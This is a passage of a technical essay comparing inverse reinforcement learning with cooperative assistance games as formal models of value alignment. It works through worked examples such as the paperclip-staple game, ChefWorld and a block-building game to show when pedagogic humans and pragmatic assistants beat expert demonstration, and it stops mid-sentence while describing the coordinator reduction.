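# Two-player models with unequal information and single-agent inverse reinforcement learning as formal accounts of value alignment

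## Inverse reinforcement learning, assistance games and the question between them

Value alignment is the problem of getting an artificial agent to pursue what the people it serves want. Engineers usually specify an agent's goal as a numerical score, called the reward, and use an optimisation procedure to find the behaviour that collects the most of it. A reward that looks sensible can produce absurd behaviour. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) takes an example from a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in which a designer rewards a vacuum robot for the action of cleaning up dirt. The best policy under that reward is to dump the dirt back on the floor and clean it up again, indefinitely. The robot optimises the reward correctly, but the reward doesn't capture what the designer wanted.

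In his doctoral thesis, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell (2021) finds the same failure in recommender systems that select online content to maximise engagement and end up promoting polarising or addictive material. He expects such mistakes to do more harm as systems improve, because a stronger optimiser exploits more of the gap between the stated goal and the intended one.

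One response is to have the machine infer the reward from what people do, so that nobody has to write it by hand. Researchers have formalised this idea in two ways. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a single agent watches a person and works out which reward function the person's behaviour serves. In an assistance game, the person and the machine are both players and share one reward function, but at the start only the person knows what it is. The two models differ in whether they treat the person as a source of data or as a decision-maker.

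### Planning with a visible state and with a hidden one

Both models build on the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of sequential decision-making. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, probabilities $T(s' \mid s, a)$ for the next state given the current state and action, a reward function $R(s, a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$. For a robot in a kitchen, the state might record where the robot is standing and whether the kettle is full. "Markov" means that the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state, either by naming one action or by giving probabilities for several. Solving an MDP means finding the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards.

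The quantity that does most of the work in IRL is the action value $Q(s, a)$, the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and behaves optimally from then on:

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

An optimal agent simply takes the action with the highest $Q$ in whatever state it finds itself.

In a partially observed Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent cannot see the state. It receives observations whose probabilities depend on the state, as a doctor sees symptoms and not the disease. One observation is rarely enough, so a good policy has to use the agent's whole history of observations and actions. That history grows at every step, but the agent can compress it without loss into a belief, a probability distribution over the possible states that it updates by Bayes' rule. The hidden part of the state can be what another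 person wants, in which case the observations are that person's actions.

### Inferring a reward from behaviour

A planner computes behaviour from an MDP. IRL does the reverse, inferring the MDP's reward function from behaviour and the rest of the MDP. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) posed the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour, and the definition has changed little since. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes the algorithms as inferring a reward function that explains an expert's demonstrations.

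As Hadfield-Menell points out, a learner with enough data can discover how the physical world works, but it cannot discover a person's goal without some assumption about how goals produce behaviour. A man who takes the stairs every day may like exercise and be good at getting it, or he may hate exercise and be bad at avoiding it, and his behaviour would look the same in both cases. Classical IRL makes the demonstration-by-expert assumption that the human acts optimally for the task, as if no assistant were watching.

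Many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with any behaviour. Ng and Russell therefore began by characterising the whole set of reward functions under which a given policy is optimal. Bayesian versions of IRL also keep the whole set, but they label each candidate reward function with a parameter $\theta$, give each $\theta$ a prior probability, and revise these probabilities as evidence comes in.

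Strict optimality is also too brittle for real people, since a single slip would rule out the true goal for good. The usual repair is to model the human as Boltzmann-rational, which means that she chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value:

$$\pi_H(a \mid s; \theta) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a;\theta)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(s,a';\theta)}}.$$

The number $\beta$ measures how reliable she is. At $\beta = 0$ she acts at random, and as $\beta$ grows she approaches the perfect expert. The model keeps the demonstration-by-expert assumption but adds noise. She makes mistakes while pursuing the task and nothing else. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still adopts this model as the standard one.

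If the human's choices are independent of one another once $\theta$ is given, Bayes' rule turns a record $D$ of states and actions into a posterior:

$$P(\theta \mid D) \propto P(\theta) \prod_{(s,a) \in D} \pi_H(a \mid s; \theta).$$

A small case shows the arithmetic. A woman in a kitchen wants either coffee or tea, and the assistant begins by giving each a probability of one half. She can reach for the coffee grinder or for the teapot. Let reaching for the grinder have value 2 if she wants coffee and 1 if she wants tea (she would have to put it back and start again), and let the teapot have the reverse values. With $\beta = 1$, a coffee drinker reaches for the grinder with probability $e^2/(e^2+e^1) \approx 0.73$ and a tea drinker with probability about 0.27. The assistant sees her take the grinder. Its new probability for coffee is

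$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.73}{0.5 \times 0.73 + 0.5 \times 0.27} = 0.73.$$

If the assistant had assumed she was more reliable, with $\beta = 3$, the same gesture would have raised its probability for coffee to 95%. If it had started with a probability of only 20% for coffee, then with $\beta = 1$ it would have ended at about 40% and still considered tea more likely.

Suppose she fills the kettle first, which is sensible whichever drink she wants. If that action has the same probability under both goals, the two likelihoods cancel and the assistant's belief about her goal does not change.

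Using the formula takes a lot of computation because it contains $Q(s,a;\theta)$, which requires solving a planning problem for every candidate $\theta$. Many methods avoid working through all the candidates by stepping from one to another and comparing only those two. As *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024) notes, the ratio of their likelihoods is enough to decide whether to move.

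IRL ends once the reward function has been estimated. For the machine to help anyone, it needs a second step in which it acts on that estimate. Estimating a reward function from human input and then optimising the estimate is called reward learning. The optimisation can account for remaining uncertainty about the reward. In the 2026 variational paper, the goal is an "apprentice" policy that does well under the unknown reward, judged either by its average return or by a measure that gives more weight to bad outcomes.

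### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called their game cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL. "Assistance game" has since become the common term, though strictly CIRL is one kind of assistance game. *AssistanceZero* (2025), a paper on solving such games at larger scale, traces the idea to the 2016 CIRL paper and to earlier work by Fern and colleagues on "hidden-goal MDPs", which treat the human as part of the environment. Hadfield-Menell told Filan in a 2021 podcast interview that he meant CIRL as the simplest base case, with one human who knows her goal and a goal that never changes. That makes it the natural case to compare with IRL.

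Formally, the game is a tuple $\langle S, \{A_H, A_R\}, T, \{\Theta, R\}, P_0, \gamma \rangle$, with these parts:

- $S$, the states of the world, which both players can see;
- $A_H$ and $A_R$, the actions open to the human and to the assistant (the R stands for "robot");
- $T(s' \mid s, a_H, a_R)$, the probability of each next state, which now depends on what both players do;
- $\Theta$, the possible reward parameters, of which one, $\theta$, is the true one and stays fixed throughout;
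- $R(s, a_H, a_R; \theta)$, the reward, which is the same for both players;
- $P_0(s_0, \theta)$, a prior over starting states and reward parameters that both players know;
- $\gamma$, the discount factor.

The game begins with a starting state and a $\theta$ drawn at random from $P_0$. The human sees both. The assistant sees only the state, though it knows the distribution $P_0$. In each round, the two players look at the current state and choose their actions. Both then earn the reward and see what the other did, and the world moves to a new state. In the kitchen, the woman might take the grinder while the assistant fills the kettle, which is useful for either drink. Having seen her take the grinder, the assistant revises its belief about $\theta$, and in the next round it can fetch the milk or leave it in the fridge.

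The assistant receives the reward but does not observe it. Under the 2016 definition, its policy can depend on past states and actions but not on past rewards. If the assistant could observe its rewards, it could often infer $\theta$ from them and would have little need to interpret the human's behavior.

Later papers vary the order of moves. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, let the human see the assistant's action before choosing her own, on the ground that people can usually tell what a robot is about to do from the start of its movement. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) it is the assistant that moves with knowledge of the human's action. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, use a bare version in which each round is complete in itself: the human's policy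 $\pi_H$ turns her preference into an action, and the assistant's policy $\pi_R$ turns the action it has seen into one of its own. If $\theta$ has prior probability $P(\theta)$, the pair can expect to earn

$$V(\pi_H, \pi_R) = \sum_{\theta} P(\theta)\; R\big(\pi_H(\theta),\, \pi_R(\pi_H(\theta));\, \theta\big).$$

An assistance game is a common-payoff game, meaning that the human and the assistant receive the same payoff. Neither can gain at the other's expense, and all the difficulty comes from the assistant's ignorance of $\theta$. Economists' principal-agent models, such as those of an employer and an employee, add a real difference of interests. The reward in an assistance game has no separate term for teaching or learning. If the human teaches and the assistant learns, it is because a better-informed assistant obtains more reward for both.

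Much of the later argument depends on the difference between a best response and an optimal policy pair. A best response is the policy that earns the most against a given, fixed policy of the other player. An optimal policy pair is a human policy and an assistant policy that together earn the most possible. Fisac and colleagues illustrate the difference with an example in which a human presses a red or blue button and the assistant then fetches a red or blue object. Suppose that she is equally likely to want either colour and that the right object is worth 1. If she presses the colour she wants and the assistant fetches the colour she pressed, they always earn 1. They also always earn 1 if both treat red as meaning blue and blue as meaning red, so both pairs are optimal. If she instead always presses red and the assistant always fetches red, whatever she presses, neither can do better by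 changing policy alone. Each policy is therefore a best response to the other, but the pair earns only one half on average.

If the human in this example follows the natural convention while the assistant follows the perverse one, they get no reward, although each one's strategy belongs to an optimal pair. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wrote that the optimal pair is the best the two could do if they could coordinate perfectly before the human learns $\theta$. They added that finding this pair is not the same as solving the game, because no one can program the human.

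### Two objections to plain inverse reinforcement learning

If IRL can recover what people want, why add a second player? *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, a researcher's retrospective, describes the naive plan people had at the time: take a large database of human behaviour, run IRL on it to recover human values, and train an AI to maximise the result. The 2016 paper opens with two objections, both involving coffee, to this kind of plan.

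One problem with IRL is that a robot that correctly infers from people's morning behaviour that they want coffee, and adopts that reward as its own, will get itself a cup. Hadfield-Menell gave Filan a fuller example, in which the robot watches someone's morning routine, then washes its own face and tries to drink. It should instead have the coffee ready while the person is still washing.

He and his co-authors call this flaw "easily fixed", and they are right. The robot's objective is always to maximise reward for the human, and it gets better at this as it learns her reward function. The problem arises when the reward is written as "coffee in the hands of whoever is acting", but not when it is written as "coffee in her hands". The fix doesn't require the human to be a player, since a single agent with a hidden goal parameter in its state can have exactly the same objective. The wanting-coffee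 problem is therefore no argument for the game, and Hadfield-Menell himself told Filan that the change was a minor tweak.

The other objection is that efficient behaviour makes a poor lesson. Someone who makes a quick cup of coffee in front of a robot has shown it one path through the task on a day when nothing went wrong. A person who wanted the robot to learn would explain the steps, point out where the spare coffee is, and show it what to do about a pot left too long on the hot plate. The robot, for its part, might ask what the button with the steam symbol does, or have a go and produce something undrinkable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues hold that none of this fits the standard IRL framework. (They also prove that in some games expert demonstration is not the human's best choice.)

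This objection combines two limitations of IRL that *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) separates: the robot is a passive observer, and the human acts as an expert in isolation, ignoring the robot's need to learn. The passivity is less serious because single-agent methods can avoid it. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a version in which the learner picks the starting state for each new demonstration to reduce its uncertainty the most, which is a way of asking questions that involves no second player.

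The human's side is harder to fix. In the Boltzmann formula, her choice depends only on the state and on $\theta$, not on what the assistant already believes. In an assistance game, her policy may depend on the whole history of play, and through that on the assistant's belief. The difference matters because teaching the assistant her preferences is pointless once it has learned them. Someone using a coffee machine for the first time, to take an example from Hadfield-Menell's thesis, might spend five minutes telling it about her tastes, but only if she is thinking of future mornings and the machine doesn't already have this information. A fixed rule from states and goals to actions cannot express this dependence on what the machine has already learned.

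Hadfield-Menell went further with Filan, saying that under IRL you cannot describe your goals to a system in natural language and can only show it how you would like it to talk. Strictly, that is correct, because under the demonstration-by-expert assumption speech is just another task at which the speaker is an expert. But a single agent can still use sentences as evidence about $\theta$ if its designer supplies a rule for how people with different goals speak. Such a rule describes someone who is trying to inform, so the designer has dropped the demonstration-by-expert assumption without adding a player. Much of the disagreement is about how strong the case for the game remains once the designer has done this.

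### Three senses of "needed"

Claims that alignment needs a two-player model can mean quite different things, and evidence for one of them may be no evidence for another.

The boldest claim for assistance games is that value alignment cannot be stated without a game. Fisac and colleagues call value alignment "fundamentally a multi-agent problem" because a second agent, the human, determines the objective. That premise is true, but it does not establish the conclusion by itself, because a single-agent model can also include a human whose goal is the objective. Whether a game is needed depends on whether the human's choice of how to behave is part of the problem. If it is, a model that fixes her behaviour in advance omits part of what it was supposed to describe. If her behaviour is simply given, a model with one decision-maker is enough.

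The game might instead be needed to reach the best outcome. This can be tested mathematically, at least for individual games, by comparing the expected reward of the optimal policy pair with the expected reward when the human demonstrates as an expert and the assistant does IRL. Even if only a two-player description states the problem completely, its optimal policies might be the same in many games as those the simpler method produces.

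Last, the game might be needed to do better in practice, where errors and the amount of computation matter. A proof about optimal pairs of strategies assumes that the human follows hers. Real people may not, and then the assistant has a wrong model of the person, which is called misspecification. An assistant that expects a lesson may read one into an idle gesture, and in the button game a mistaken convention was worse than none. IRL can make the opposite error, because a person who knows that a robot is watching may well start to teach while the robot assumes that she is just going about her routine. Which error does more damage, and how often each occurs, are empirical questions. Hadfield-Menell was modest about this practical claim when Filan asked him what listeners should not expect from assistance games. He called them first and foremost an analytical tool, and said that building current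 systems as solutions to such games would not by itself meaningfully reduce existential risk, because the available inference methods could not track the kinds of uncertainty that advanced systems would require.

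## Proofs that expert demonstrations are not the best way to teach

When a human demonstrates expert behavior and an assistant learns from it by inverse reinforcement learning, the two do not always reach the best outcome. In a game about office supplies, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found another pair of policies that earns more reward. Each player acts only once, and the game is small enough to solve by hand.

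### Apprenticeship in two phases

Robots often learn by apprenticeship, in which a person shows the robot how to do a task and the robot then does a similar task alone. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors model this as an assistance game with a learning phase, in which the human and the robot take turns acting, and a deployment phase, in which only the robot acts. Demonstrations have real results and rewards count in both phases, so a human who demonstrates something other than what she most wants loses some reward during the learning phase.

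The deployment phase is the easier one to analyse. The human no longer acts and the assistant doesn't observe its rewards, so nothing it sees from then on can teach it anything about $\theta$. Whatever policy $\pi$ it picks, the states it passes through have the same probabilities for every $\theta$. If $b(\theta)$ is its belief at the end of the learning phase, its expected reward is

$$\sum_{\theta} b(\theta)\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t;\theta)\Big] = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \sum_{\theta} b(\theta)\, R(s_t,a_t;\theta)\Big].$$

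The right-hand side is the value of $\pi$ in an ordinary MDP whose reward function is the average of the candidates, weighted by the assistant's belief. When the reward is linear in $\theta$, as it is in the office-supplies game, this average is the reward function for the mean $\theta$. So in deployment, the assistant's optimal policy maximises reward for the mean $\theta$ under its belief, which is Theorem 2 of the 2016 paper. The theorem extends a result Ramachandran and Amir proved for Bayesian IRL.

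An assistant that assigns probability 1/2 each to $\theta = 0$ and $\theta = 1$ will act on the mean, behaving as though $\theta$ were 1/2 even though it has ruled that value out, because doing so maximizes its expected reward. If it could still ask a question during deployment, the mean would not be enough to determine its behaviour, since it would also have to consider the value of an answer.

### Paperclips and staples

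In a two-move game, a human and an assistant make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the human and a staple is worth $1-\theta$, where $\theta$ lies between 0 and 1 and every value is equally likely at the start. She goes first and makes two staples, one of each, or two paperclips. The assistant sees what she made and then makes 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips.

Suppose she acts as an expert, which here means maximizing the value of her own two items. She makes two staples if $\theta$ is below 1/2 and two paperclips if it is above. At exactly 1/2, all three options are worth 1, and in the proof she makes one of each.

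If she makes two staples, an assistant doing IRL concludes that $\theta$ lies between 0 and 1/2, with a mean of 1/4. It then expects 90 staples to be worth $90 \times 3/4 = 67.5$ and 90 paperclips to be worth 22.5. Fifty of each is worth 50 whatever $\theta$ is, because a paperclip and a staple together are always worth 1. So it makes 90 staples. By symmetry, it makes 90 paperclips if she makes two paperclips. If she makes one of each, it concludes that $\theta$ is 1/2. Ninety items of one kind would then be worth 45, so it makes 50 of each.

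Now let the human take these responses into account.

| She makes | Her items are worth | The assistant makes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | $2(1-\theta)$ | 90 staples | $92(1-\theta)$ |
| 1 of each | 1 | 50 of each | 51 |
| 2 paperclips | $2\theta$ | 90 paperclips | $92\theta$ |

If she slightly prefers staples, she has to choose between the top two rows. They are equal when

$$92(1-\theta) = 51, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \theta = \tfrac{41}{92} \approx 0.446.$$

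The human should make two staples when $\theta$ is below 41/92, one staple and one paperclip when it is between 41/92 and 51/92, and two paperclips when it is above 51/92. An expert would make one of each only at $\theta = 1/2$.

When $\theta = 0.49$, two staples are worth 1.02 to the human and one paperclip plus one staple is worth 1, so an expert makes two staples. The assistant then makes 90 more, for a total value of $92 \times 0.51 = 46.92$. If the human makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02 on her own turn, but the total rises to 51.

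The assistant has no reason to change its responses once it knows that she is doing this. After seeing two staples, it believes that $\theta$ lies between 0 and 41/92, which lowers the mean from 0.25 to about 0.22, but 90 staples are the best choice for any mean below 4/9. After seeing one of each, the mean is still 1/2. Each policy is therefore a best response to the other.

The gain is real but small here. With an expert human, the total is 92 times whichever is larger, $\theta$ or $1-\theta$. The larger of the two averages 3/4 under the uniform prior, so the pair expects to earn 69. At the equilibrium it expects

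$$2\int_0^{41/92} 92(1-\theta)\,d\theta \;+\; \frac{10}{92}\times 51 \;\approx\; 63.73 + 5.54 \;=\; 69.27.$$

That is an improvement of about 0.4%. The human departs from expert behaviour for only 11% of the possible values of $\theta$, and in those cases the pair gains 2.5 on average. If the assistant were told $\theta$, the pair would average only 69.28, so teaching in this game recovers nearly everything the pair loses because the assistant doesn't know $\theta$.

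### What the counterexample proves

Write $\pi^E$ for the expert policy and $\mathrm{br}(\pi)$ for the best response to a policy $\pi$. Theorem 3 of the 2016 paper states that there exist apprenticeship games in which

$$\mathrm{br}(\mathrm{br}(\pi^E)) \neq \pi^E.$$

The inner $\mathrm{br}$ is the assistant's best response to an expert, which is to run IRL and then act on the mean reward estimate. The outer $\mathrm{br}$ is the human's best response to that assistant. In the office-supplies game, her best response earns strictly more than expert behaviour, so an expert demonstrator and an IRL assistant are not an optimal policy pair. The theorem concerns the best reachable outcome.

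"There exist games" is a weak claim, and one example is enough to prove it. It refutes the idea that an expert demonstration is always the best thing to show an assistant that does IRL, but it does not show how common such games are, how much the pair loses in them, or whether the assistant should do anything differently. In the office-supplies game, the IRL assistant already has the policy it needs for the optimal pair, and the whole improvement comes from the human. A designer who had never heard of assistance games would have built the right assistant but wrongly predicted how people would use it.

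Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors say that designers should expect experienced users to give demonstrations that make the robot learn fast, even if those demonstrations earn less immediate reward. The user then has a reason to break the assumption that the robot's inference relies on.

In his thesis, Hadfield-Menell restates the theorem for a Boltzmann-rational human instead of a perfect expert. This makes the inequality close to trivial. A Boltzmann-rational human sometimes takes an inferior action, and a best response never does, so the two differ in almost any game. The worked example proves the version without noise, which is more informative.

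The referees of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' 2016 submission had doubts about the result, and one called the proof mathematically unsound. The version in the thesis gives both players' decision rules explicitly, and its arithmetic is correct.

Another referee asked whether the result depends on the human and the assistant having different actions. In a game this simple, it does. Suppose that both choose once from the same list and each choice earns the same reward whoever makes it. An expert picks the best item, and the assistant can do no better than copy her, so teaching adds nothing. In the office-supplies game, the assistant has a good compromise available (50 of each, instead of 90 of one kind) but the human has a poor one, so the assistant can't learn enough about its own best choice from seeing hers.

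Even when the human and the robot can take the same actions, expert demonstrations can still be worse for teaching. In the navigation task that the 2016 paper simulates, the human steers the robot, which later acts alone from a different starting place. Demonstrations meant to teach worked better than expert ones. A driver who goes straight to the best spot on the map shows that it is good but nothing about the second-best spot, which may be nearer from the robot's new starting place.

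The referees also wondered whether that experiment favoured teaching because the robot received only one demonstration. More data would often help an IRL assistant, but repeating the same demonstration may not. A human with $\theta = 0.49$ who acts as an expert makes two staples every time, so a hundred demonstrations give the assistant no more information about $\theta$ than one. To reveal more, she would have to demonstrate something else, by choice or because the assistant set her a different task.

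Solving for the best lesson by going through every possibility is feasible with three actions each and hopeless in a large task. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore propose a shortcut for rewards that are a weighted sum of features, such as how much time the robot spends near each of several landmarks. Policies with the same expected feature totals earn the same reward, so an assistant that takes the human for an expert tries to reproduce the totals it has seen. The human should then choose the demonstration $\tau$ that maximises

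$$\phi(\tau)^\top \theta \;-\; \eta\, \lVert \phi_\theta - \phi(\tau) \rVert^2.$$

Here $\phi(\tau)$ are the feature totals of the demonstration and $\phi_\theta$ are the totals the assistant would expect from someone with her $\theta$, averaged over all the paths such a person might take. The first term is the reward from the demonstration. The second penalises her for a demonstration that represents her preferences badly, and $\eta$ sets the weight of that penalty. The rule only approximates her best response, because a difference in feature totals only roughly measures the reward the assistant would lose.

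### Pedagogic humans and pragmatic assistants

In the office-supplies game, only the human had to change. In other games the assistant has to change too, because the human's teaching is wasted if the assistant doesn't recognize it as teaching. Fisac and colleagues call the human pedagogic when she chooses actions partly to inform the assistant, and the assistant pragmatic when it interprets her actions assuming she does this. A literal human simply pursues the task, and a literal assistant assumes that this is all she is doing.

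The word "pragmatic" comes from the study of language. When a guest says that some of the biscuits were good, the host can infer that others were not. The sentence alone doesn't imply this, so the host has to consider what the guest would have said if all of them had been good.

Reasoning of this kind threatens to go on for ever. The assistant needs a belief about her goal, she needs a belief about that belief, the assistant needs a belief about hers, and so on. The 2016 paper avoids the regress by letting two perfectly rational players agree on their policies in advance. Fisac and his co-authors wanted a solution for people, who are neither perfectly rational nor available for a planning meeting. They looked for a fixed point, a way of acting and a way of interpreting that fit each other:

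$$\pi_H(a_H \mid s, b, a_R;\theta) \propto e^{\beta Q(s,b,a_H,a_R;\theta)}, \qquad b'(\theta) \propto \pi_H(a_H \mid s,b,a_R;\theta)\, b(\theta).$$

The left-hand formula is the Boltzmann model, except that the value $Q$ now depends on the assistant's belief $b$ as well as on the state, so an action can be valuable because it will correct a mistaken belief. The right-hand formula is Bayes' rule, which gives the new belief $b'$. The definitions are circular because the value of an action depends on how the belief will change, that change depends on her policy, and her policy depends on the value. Fisac and colleagues solve these equations for the last step of the game and then work backwards one step at a time.

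They took the fixed point from cognitive scientists' models of teaching, in which a teacher chooses examples that lead a learner to the right hypothesis. Unlike that teacher, the human in their model teaches only to get the task done.

A kitchen game called ChefWorld illustrates the method. A human wants soup, but the assistant starts out believing she wants salad. Soup needs puréed tomatoes, toast and no spinach; salad needs chopped spinach, chopped tomatoes and toast. Either player can chop and slice, but only the assistant can purée and toast. The human can't or won't say which dish she wants. On her second turn she waits. A pragmatic assistant reasons that someone who wanted salad would have used that turn to add spinach, so she must want soup. A literal assistant assumes she is behaving as if it already knew the recipe. It never recovers from its initial mistake, even when its planning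 takes into account everything it might still learn.

Her actions are the same in both cases, and only the interpretation of them differs. This is the reverse of the office-supplies game, where the assistant's policy stayed the same and hers changed.

Fisac and colleagues also solved a version with four recipes in which the assistant starts with no idea which one the human wants. They computed how often the pair would cook the right meal at different levels of human reliability.

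| Human's reliability $\beta$ | Expert human, IRL assistant | Pedagogic human, pragmatic assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 29% |
| 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| 5 | 46% | 97% |
| perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

These differences are far larger than the 0.4% in the office-supplies game. In the bottom row the human makes no mistakes, yet the IRL pair still fails 29% of the time, so noise can't be the whole explanation. In the top row the advantage nearly disappears, because a human who is that erratic can't convey much however hard she tries. But the percentages come from solving the model, without human participants, and in every row the assistant has an exactly correct model of the human.

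### A ceiling on what one action can reveal

*One Step to Alignment*, Lazarski's undergraduate thesis at Princeton (2026), explains why the literal assistant fails even with a perfect expert. If the assistant assumes that the human acts in isolation, there is a hard limit on what it can learn from one action, no matter how rational she is. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, by Lazarski and Fisac, develops the result with a game about building blocks.

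A human and an assistant take turns placing blocks to build one of two shapes, and only the human knows which. She doesn't care where the shape stands or which way it faces, so the assistant learns nothing from her first block. The assistant places a second block on top of it, which fits both shapes. Each player has one block left. The low shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. A correctly placed block earns 1 point, and a misplaced block loses 1.

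Suppose that she puts her block at the side. For a literal expert who wants the low shape, this is the only good move. For one who wants the tall shape, side and top are equally good, and the model has her pick between them at random. So the move has probability 1 under the low shape and 1/2 under the tall one. If the assistant gave the low shape a probability of $b$ beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

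$$\frac{b \times 1}{b \times 1 + (1-b)\times \tfrac12} = \frac{2b}{1+b}.$$

This is the ceiling, and it is below 1 for any $b$ below 1. Making her more rational can't raise it, because the formula already describes a perfect expert. An assistant that starts at 1/2 gets to 2/3, while one that starts at 0.2 gets only to 1/3.

The assistant now places the last block, and it will choose the side only if it thinks the low shape at least as likely as the tall one. The ceiling reaches 1/2 when $b = 1/3$. If $b$ is lower, they build the tall shape even when the human wants the low one. If she puts her block at the side, the assistant still thinks the tall shape more likely and puts its own on top. If she puts hers on top, the assistant becomes certain of the tall shape and puts its own at the side. Lazarski and Fisac call such an assistant incorrigible in the short term, meaning that nothing she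 can do in that step will correct it.

With more goals, the assistant still takes each goal for which the observed action is optimal, divides its prior probability by the number of actions that are optimal for that goal, and rescales the results to add up to 1. It therefore cannot narrow several goals down to one by observing an action that is optimal for all of them.

The limit applies to a single inference, so repeated observations may overcome it. In the block game, a move to the side doubles the odds of the low shape against the tall one. If the person faced the same choice repeatedly and chose independently each time, an assistant that began at odds of one to four would reach even odds after two such moves and two to one after three. The block game ends before that can happen. The limit is harmful when the assistant has to act on little evidence and can't undo its actions.

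To get past this problem, Lazarski and Fisac model the human and the assistant at successive levels of reasoning. The expert human ignores the assistant, and the literal assistant assumes the human is such an expert. The pedagogic human predicts how the literal assistant will respond to each of her moves, and the pragmatic assistant interprets her as that pedagogic human. The pragmatic assistant is the only one they would build, and the other three are steps in its reasoning.

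The calculation relies on a small amount of noise. Let $b$ be 0.2, and let the imagined literal assistant be Boltzmann-rational with a reliability of 1. If the human puts her block at the side, this assistant replies at the side with probability 0.34. If she puts it on top, the assistant is certain that she wants the tall shape and replies at the side with probability 0.88. A human who wants the tall shape can expect 1.76 from the top move and 1.32 from the side move. Both moves are equally good for the task itself, but the top move is better for her once she considers how the assistant will interpret it. A human who wants the low shape prefers the side move, which gives her an expected 0.68, compared with −0.24 for the top move.

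In the limit of perfect rationality, she places a block at the side only when she wants the low shape and on top only when she wants the tall one. When the pragmatic assistant sees a block at the side, it becomes certain that she wants the low shape and completes it. This works for any $b$ above 0, so the ceiling no longer applies.

The pedagogic human differs from the literal expert only in how it breaks ties. The literal expert was indifferent between two ways to build the tall shape, while the pedagogic human always picks the unambiguous one. An IRL assistant would have drawn the same conclusion, without levels or a second player, if a designer had programmed it to assume that people who want the tall shape start with the top. But the designer would have needed to know which rule to write down, and the reasoning in levels provides a way to derive it.

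### How often one round is enough

For a certain class of games, *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* proves that this single round of reasoning reaches an optimal policy pair for the whole game, including any steps still to come, under strict conditions. Every possible goal must have at least one action that signals it, and no action may be the pedagogic human's best choice for two different goals. The signalling action must also belong to a plan that would be best if the assistant knew the goal from the start. Finally, both players must be perfectly rational, in the limit. Under these conditions, the assistant knows the goal after one action, and the pair does as well as if the assistant had known it from the start, which is the best any pair can do.

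The paper doesn't estimate how often these conditions hold, and they exclude many games. A human with three possible actions can signal at most three goals, so the conditions fail in any game with a continuous range of preferences, including the office-supplies game. Suppose that $\theta$ in that game could only be 0.2, 0.49 or 0.8. Each value would then have its own signal, but the action that signals 0.49 gives her 0.02 less reward, so the theorem still doesn't apply. One round still produces the optimal pair, so the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The paper leaves games in which one action signals several goals to future work. Tasks like the block game, with a few distinct goals and several equally good ways to reach each, are probably the best candidates for meeting the conditions.

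Rationality is the more worrying condition. With $b$ at 0.2 and the imagined assistant as noisy as before, a pedagogic human with a reliability of 5 brings the pragmatic assistant's probability for the low shape to 71%. With a reliability of 1, she brings it only to 31%, and the assistant builds the wrong shape. A more reliable imagined assistant makes this worse. At a reliability of 10, it almost always builds the tall shape whatever she does, so her moves hardly differ in value, and her own reliability would have to exceed 500 for her to convey that she wants the low shape. The designer can avoid this by choosing a noisier imagined assistant, but the real human has to reason as though she were facing that same assistant.

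The human may not reason about the assistant at all. Milli and Dragan (2019) prove in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* that in any common-payoff game, a pragmatic assistant paired with a literal human does no better than a literal assistant would. In the block game with rational players and $b$ at 0.2, the literal pair averages 1.6 out of a possible 2, and the pedagogic human with the pragmatic assistant averages the full 2. A pragmatic assistant with a literal human averages 1.2, because half the people who want the tall shape start at the side and get the low one. Relying on the human to be pedagogic becomes riskier as $b$ falls. At 0.01, compared with the literal pair, a pragmatic assistant gains 0.02 if she is pedagogic and loses 0.97 if she is not.

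Lazarski and Fisac reply to this objection that a pragmatic assistant gives the human more control over the outcome even when its model of her is inaccurate. The block game supports this claim. With a pragmatic assistant, someone who gets the low shape by mistake can start with the top next time. With a literal assistant and a prior below 1/3, a person who wants the low shape can't correct the mistake by changing her move, because neither move will produce it.

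## When the two-player game reduces to a one-agent problem

Theorem 3 established that an expert demonstrator and an IRL assistant can fall short of the best outcome, but not whether finding that outcome requires a model with two decision-makers. Two results turn an assistance game into a POMDP, which has only one decision-maker. In the coordinator reduction, an imaginary third party chooses the policies of both players. In the fixed-human reduction, the designer sets the human's policy beforehand, so only the assistant makes decisions. Both reductions produce a POMDP whose hidden part is $\theta$, but they have very different implications for whether the human has to be a player.

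### A coordinator who programs both players

Imagine a coordinator who sees everything that both players can see, namely the state of the world and all past actions, but not $\theta$. In each round he tells the assistant what to do. He can't simply do the same for the human, because the right action for her may depend on $\theta$, so he hands her a rule $\delta$ that names an action for every possible $\theta$. She looks up her own $\theta$ and does what the rule prescribes. Her action then eliminates every value for which the rule prescribed something else:

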